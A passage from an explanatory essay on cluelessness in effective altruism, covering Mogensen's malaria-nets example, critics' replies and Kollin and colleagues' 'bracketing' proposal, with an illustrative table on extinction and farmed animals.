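If tiny changes in extinction risk can dominate a comparison, other good deeds are also hard to compare. Mogensen compares malaria nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Nets save lives cheaply, but they also affect population size, economic growth and the environment, and so perhaps the risk of extinction, though nobody knows whether they raise or lower it. So many future lives are at stake that a change of even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh the lives saved. On the maximality rule, an impartial altruist therefore need not prefer the nets. Since cluelessness also affects the case for malaria nets, it is not by itself a reason to move money to them from asteroid defence.

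Some people conclude that the argument must contain a mistake. Greaves points out that choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine all involve reasons that are hard to weigh, and that constant paralysis over such choices would look pathological. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* grants that it can be extremely difficult to tell what would be best, but distinguishes this from cluelessness. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* (selected for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026) recommends beginning with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of their effect on global welfare.

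Everyday choices are not a close parallel, though. A student finds out within a year or two whether a degree was a mistake, and cares mostly about a few decades of one life, whereas nobody will ever get such feedback about F − B. Even if the parallel refutes cluelessness, it doesn't show whether F − B is positive. Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which charities are best, but says he doesn't know how to defend a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty.

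### Setting aside what one cannot assess

Kollin and colleagues accept that we are often clueless but deny that this leaves altruists without guidance. They propose *bracketing*, setting aside the effects one cannot assess and deciding by the rest. In their example, a net is worth 10 to one child and a wish is worth 1 to another, while the effect on future generations depends on whether the donation depletes resources. The total for the net ranges from −60 to +15, compared with 6 for the wish, so the totals don't settle which is better. If the effect on future generations is set aside, the net is better by 10 to 1.

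Setting aside people one at a time can go badly wrong. Suppose the first of two options gives 10 to one of two strangers, nobody knows which, and 1 to a third person. The second gives 20 to the other stranger, so it always has the higher total, 20 instead of 11. But it is unclear which option is better for each stranger, and setting both strangers aside leaves only the third person, who does better under the first option. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups for which one option is clearly better, and to accept a verdict only if those groups agree.

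Suppose, using invented numbers, that averting extinction is worth +10 to people alive today, between −40 and +40 to wild animals over the next few decades, and between −3,000 and +5,000 to everyone later, and that any combination of values within these ranges is possible. Whether averting extinction is good then depends on farmed animals, including those that farmers would breed in the next few decades.

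| Effect on farmed animals | Largest groups with a clear answer | Averting extinction is |
|---|---|---|
| −8 to −2 | People and farmed animals together (+2 to +8) | Better |
| −15 to −5 | People (+10) and farmed animals (−15 to −5), separately | Neither better nor worse |
| −30 to −12 | People and farmed animals together (−20 to −2) | Worse |
| −15 to +3 | People (+10) | Better |

Ignoring the far future therefore doesn't guarantee that survival comes out better than extinction. If only animals alive today counted, human extinction would probably be bad for most farmed animals too, since they would starve. The negative figures come mainly from animals not yet born, whose lives may be miserable. The last row is odd, because becoming less sure that farmed animals have bad lives produces a clear verdict where there was none before.

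Critics also object that the verdict depends on how one groups the effects. In the second row, treating all animals as one group would make the effect on them impossible to assess, and averting extinction would become better. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing the world finely, into short episodes of people's lives or small regions of space and time, but leave open which division is right. Bracketing can also rank three options in a circle. Kollin and colleagues respond by ruling out any plan that requires a choice with clearly worse total consequences, which prevents anyone from giving up value for nothing.

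Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits. For extinction, the remaining considerations are mainly the harm to people alive today and to animals in the near future. Lewis's estimate suggests that preventing the human deaths is worthwhile but usually less cost-effective than the best health charities, unless the risk is much higher than 1 percent per century. Greaves and MacAskill, by contrast, doubt that any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for focusing on the far future. Kollin and colleagues think this overestimates how much we know about the long-term effects of our actions.

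Someone only partly convinced by these arguments might give some credence to the view that F − B cannot be estimated and some to the view that it is about +1. One recent proposal is to apply bracketing to this dispute by setting aside the view that ranks nothing and following the other, in which case reducing the risk would be better.
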